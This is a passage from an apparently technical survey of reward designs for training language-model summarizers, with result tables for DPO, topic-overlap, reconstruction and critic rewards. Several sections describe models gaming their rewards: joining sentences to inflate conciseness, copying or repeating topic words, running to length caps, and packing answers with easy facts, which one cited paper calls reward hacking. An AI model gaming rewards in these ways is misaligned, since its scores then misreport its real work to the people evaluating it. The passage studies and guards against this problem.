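Conciseness rose most, by 17.5 points, though part of that may come from joining sentences. In an example from Song and colleagues, the untrained model summarized a conversation about Thanksgiving dinner in six sentences and 113 words, while the model trained on detailed checks used one sentence of 46 words. The second summary is shorter, but because it is a single sentence, it needs only one key fact to score 100% for conciseness. None of the paper's tables gives the average number of words or sentences in the trained models' summaries, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from real shortening.

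### Trade-offs between the three qualities

The researchers also trained models on pairs chosen for one quality at a time. These are the automatic scores.

| Quality used to choose pairs | Completeness | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.3 | 86.4 | 45.0 |
| Completeness | 64.0 | 84.6 | 43.8 |
| Faithfulness | 57.7 | 94.2 | 68.6 |
| Conciseness | 49.3 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
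| Average of all three | 61.4 | 93.1 | 65.9 |

Training on completeness alone produced the largest gain in coverage and lowered the other scores by only one or two points. This side effect is far milder than the copying expected from the 400-word example, probably because DPO used only existing summaries by other models. The judge never scored new text from the summarizer in training, so the summarizer could not learn by trial and error that copying raises the score.

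Training on conciseness alone lowered completeness by nine points. Averaging the three qualities limits such losses, but it also lets a summary make up for missing facts with fewer irrelevant sentences. In the automatic evaluation, conciseness accounted for about two thirds of the total gain from training on the average, and completeness accounted for a tenth.

More data widened this difference. Increasing the number of pairs from 13,000 to 92,000 raised conciseness from 59.4% to 65.9%, but completeness only from 61.3% to 61.4%. The average score would therefore keep rising long after coverage had stopped improving. About 1,000 pairs based on human feedback raised completeness to 61.8%, but conciseness only to 50.6%.

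KTO, which learns from individual good and bad examples instead of pairs, reached almost the same average as DPO (73.0% against 73.5%), but its faithfulness was only 80.9%, below the starting model's. The researchers also trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for reinforcement learning with PPO. All three scores ended below the starting model's, with completeness at 55.8%. They attribute this to the reward model's inaccuracy.

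The key facts come from the datasets' own references, some of which are very short. References from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, yield 1.4 key facts on average, and those from broadcast interviews yield 2.6. With so few facts, completeness is close to all-or-nothing, and a summary that adds other useful information lowers its conciseness score.

### Topics and keywords

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, avoided references by rewarding overlap in topics. Qwen2.5-7B lists up to ten topic phrases for each source document and five for the summary. Another model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that the program can compute a similarity $M_{ij}$ between source topic $i$ and summary topic $j$. With $n$ source topics and $m$ summary topics,

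$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j M_{ij}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i M_{ij}.$$

The topic reward is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the source documents. A copy of a document would score very well on both, because its topics are the document's topics. Only a separate length reward discourages copying:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{summary}}|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right).$$

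The length reward equals 1 at the target length, 0.61 at one and a half times the target and 0.02 at five times. The researchers needed it because summaries in early trials were up to five times the target length. The topic reward has roughly twice as much influence on the total as the length reward.

The experiments used the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on groups of news articles (Multi-News) and on scientific abstracts (Multi-XScience). On the news, topic coverage rose from 0.513 to 0.540 and precision from 0.622 to 0.676, both scored with the reward's own measure. The reward did not use human references, but ROUGE-1 against them rose from 27.2 to 39.6. Some of that increase may come from reaching the right length, because the untrained model had no length reward. A model trained with the same length reward and a general-purpose preference model reached only 33.1, so the topic reward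 probably helped too.

GPT-4.1 compared 100 pairs of news summaries in both orders and chose the topic-trained model's summary over the untrained model's 79 times in one order and 69 in the other. On the scientific abstracts, the counts were only 57 and 54. The reward didn't use GPT-4.1, but Li and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the summaries.

Two authors checked for gaming by reading 200 randomly chosen summaries, and found no sign that the model was repeating topic words. If the sample was representative, the true rate of this repetition is probably below 1.5%. A subtler problem is that a summary can cover the right topics and still misstate the facts. "The company fired the chief executive" and "The chief executive fired the company" have the same topics, so a summarizer could keep a high reward while getting the events wrong.

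Keyword rewards have the same weakness but take little compute. For long documents with images, *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) bases half of the total reward on overlap between the summary's keywords and important terms from the source, because omissions were the most common fault in early experiments.

### Rebuilding hidden text from the summary

Another way to reward coverage without listing facts is to hide parts of the source and test whether a model can recover them with the summary's help. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a summarizer for AI agents, whose records of searches and code changes grow too long to reread.

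The program divides an agent's history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A second model, which doesn't change during training, reads the summary and the visible blocks and writes out the missing ones. A judge then estimates how much of each hidden block $i$ the model recovered (recall, $r_i$) and how much of what it wrote is correct (precision, $p_i$). If $\Omega$ is the set of hidden blocks, $|S|$ the summary's length and $L_{\max}$ the maximum length, the reward is

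$$R = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}.$$

The first part can reach 2. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, even a maximum-length summary loses only 0.1, so the penalty mainly discourages text that barely helps the reconstruction.

The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 histories, then tested whether an agent could do its job with the summaries instead of the full history. These tests don't use the reward's judge or its hidden blocks. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for web research, fixing software and answering questions about long conversations.

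| What the agent reads | Web research | Software | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Summaries by the untrained model | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Summaries trained on a judge's direct rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Summaries trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Reconstruction did better than a direct rating on all three, and the direct rating made the conversation score worse than no training. But Zhang and colleagues' trained model also wrote longer summaries, and some of the improvement may come from the extra length. Its summaries were 31% as long as the original text on the software tasks, compared with 23% for the untrained model, and 11% compared with 6% on the conversations. No people judged the summaries, and recovering every detail of a log is a different goal from picking out what a reader needs.

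With a penalty of 0.01, the summaries became needlessly long, while a penalty of 0.2 made them lose useful information, and the web research score fell to 0.45 and the conversation score to 0.38. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports a more severe tradeoff between length and information. Its summarizer condenses a model's own reasoning and earns a high reward if the model continues from the summary much as it would have from the full text. Training increased the share of source items that the summaries kept, but about a quarter of the summaries ran to the length cap. Adding a length penalty cut the median length from 419 tokens to 139, and the model's accuracy dropped sharply.

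### Packing in facts

Even with a strict length limit, a summarizer can raise its fact count by choosing facts that are easy to state instead of facts that matter. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) shows this with long answers to questions. When the reward put heavy weight on detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than before training, and a larger share of them were correct. Yet its answers won only 45.7% of comparisons with the original model's, which the researchers call reward hacking. When the model was rewarded for factual precision and relevance but not for detail, it made 23% more supported claims and won 54.4% of comparisons.

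Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, found something similar in summaries. Their summarizer reads a scientific paper in pieces and updates a summary of at most 500 tokens. A second model, the critic, supplies two rewards. The first is the average increase in the log-probability of the answers to questions about the paper when the critic sees the summary $z$. The second is the average increase in the log-probability of the summary itself when the critic sees the text $h$ that the summarizer had just read:

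$$r_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\log\frac{q(Y \mid z)}{q(Y)}, \qquad r_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{|z|}\log\frac{q(z \mid h)}{q(z)}.$$

Here $q$ is the critic's probability and $Y$ is the text of the answers. If a ten-token answer has a log-probability of −20 without the summary and −5 with it, $r_{\text{pred}}$ is 1.5.

The second reward, $r_{\text{cons}}$, is meant to discourage invented claims. Jeong and colleagues argue that rewarding reconstruction of the source isn't enough, because adding an invented sentence to true ones may not make the source harder to reconstruct. Under $r_{\text{cons}}$, an invented claim earns nothing or lowers the reward, because the source doesn't make the claim more probable. *SumOne* also partly discourages invention, because an invented claim that misleads the reconstruction lowers the reconstruction's precision.

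The tests used 338 new papers with five multiple-choice questions each. A model answered from the summary alone and scored 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1/3 for a wrong one. The table gives the average as a percentage. GPT-4.1 counted the claims that the paper supported and judged whether each summary was more useful than the untrained model's.

| Training reward | Question score | Supported claims | Preferred as more useful |
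|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 33.0 | – |
| Questions only | 54.4 | 47.3 | 62.5% |
| The two critic rewards only | 50.3 | 63.4 | 47.0% |
| All three | 66.4 | 54.0 | 72.9% |

The critic rewards alone nearly doubled the number of supported claims within the same limit, but GPT-4.1 preferred the summaries less than half the time. With all three rewards, the summaries had nine fewer supported claims on average than with the critic rewards alone, but they answered more questions and GPT-4.1 preferred them far more often. The question score is close to the training reward because the training papers came with the same kind of questions. GPT-4.1's usefulness judgments are more independent, since the summarizer and critic were Gemini models, but no people checked those judgments.
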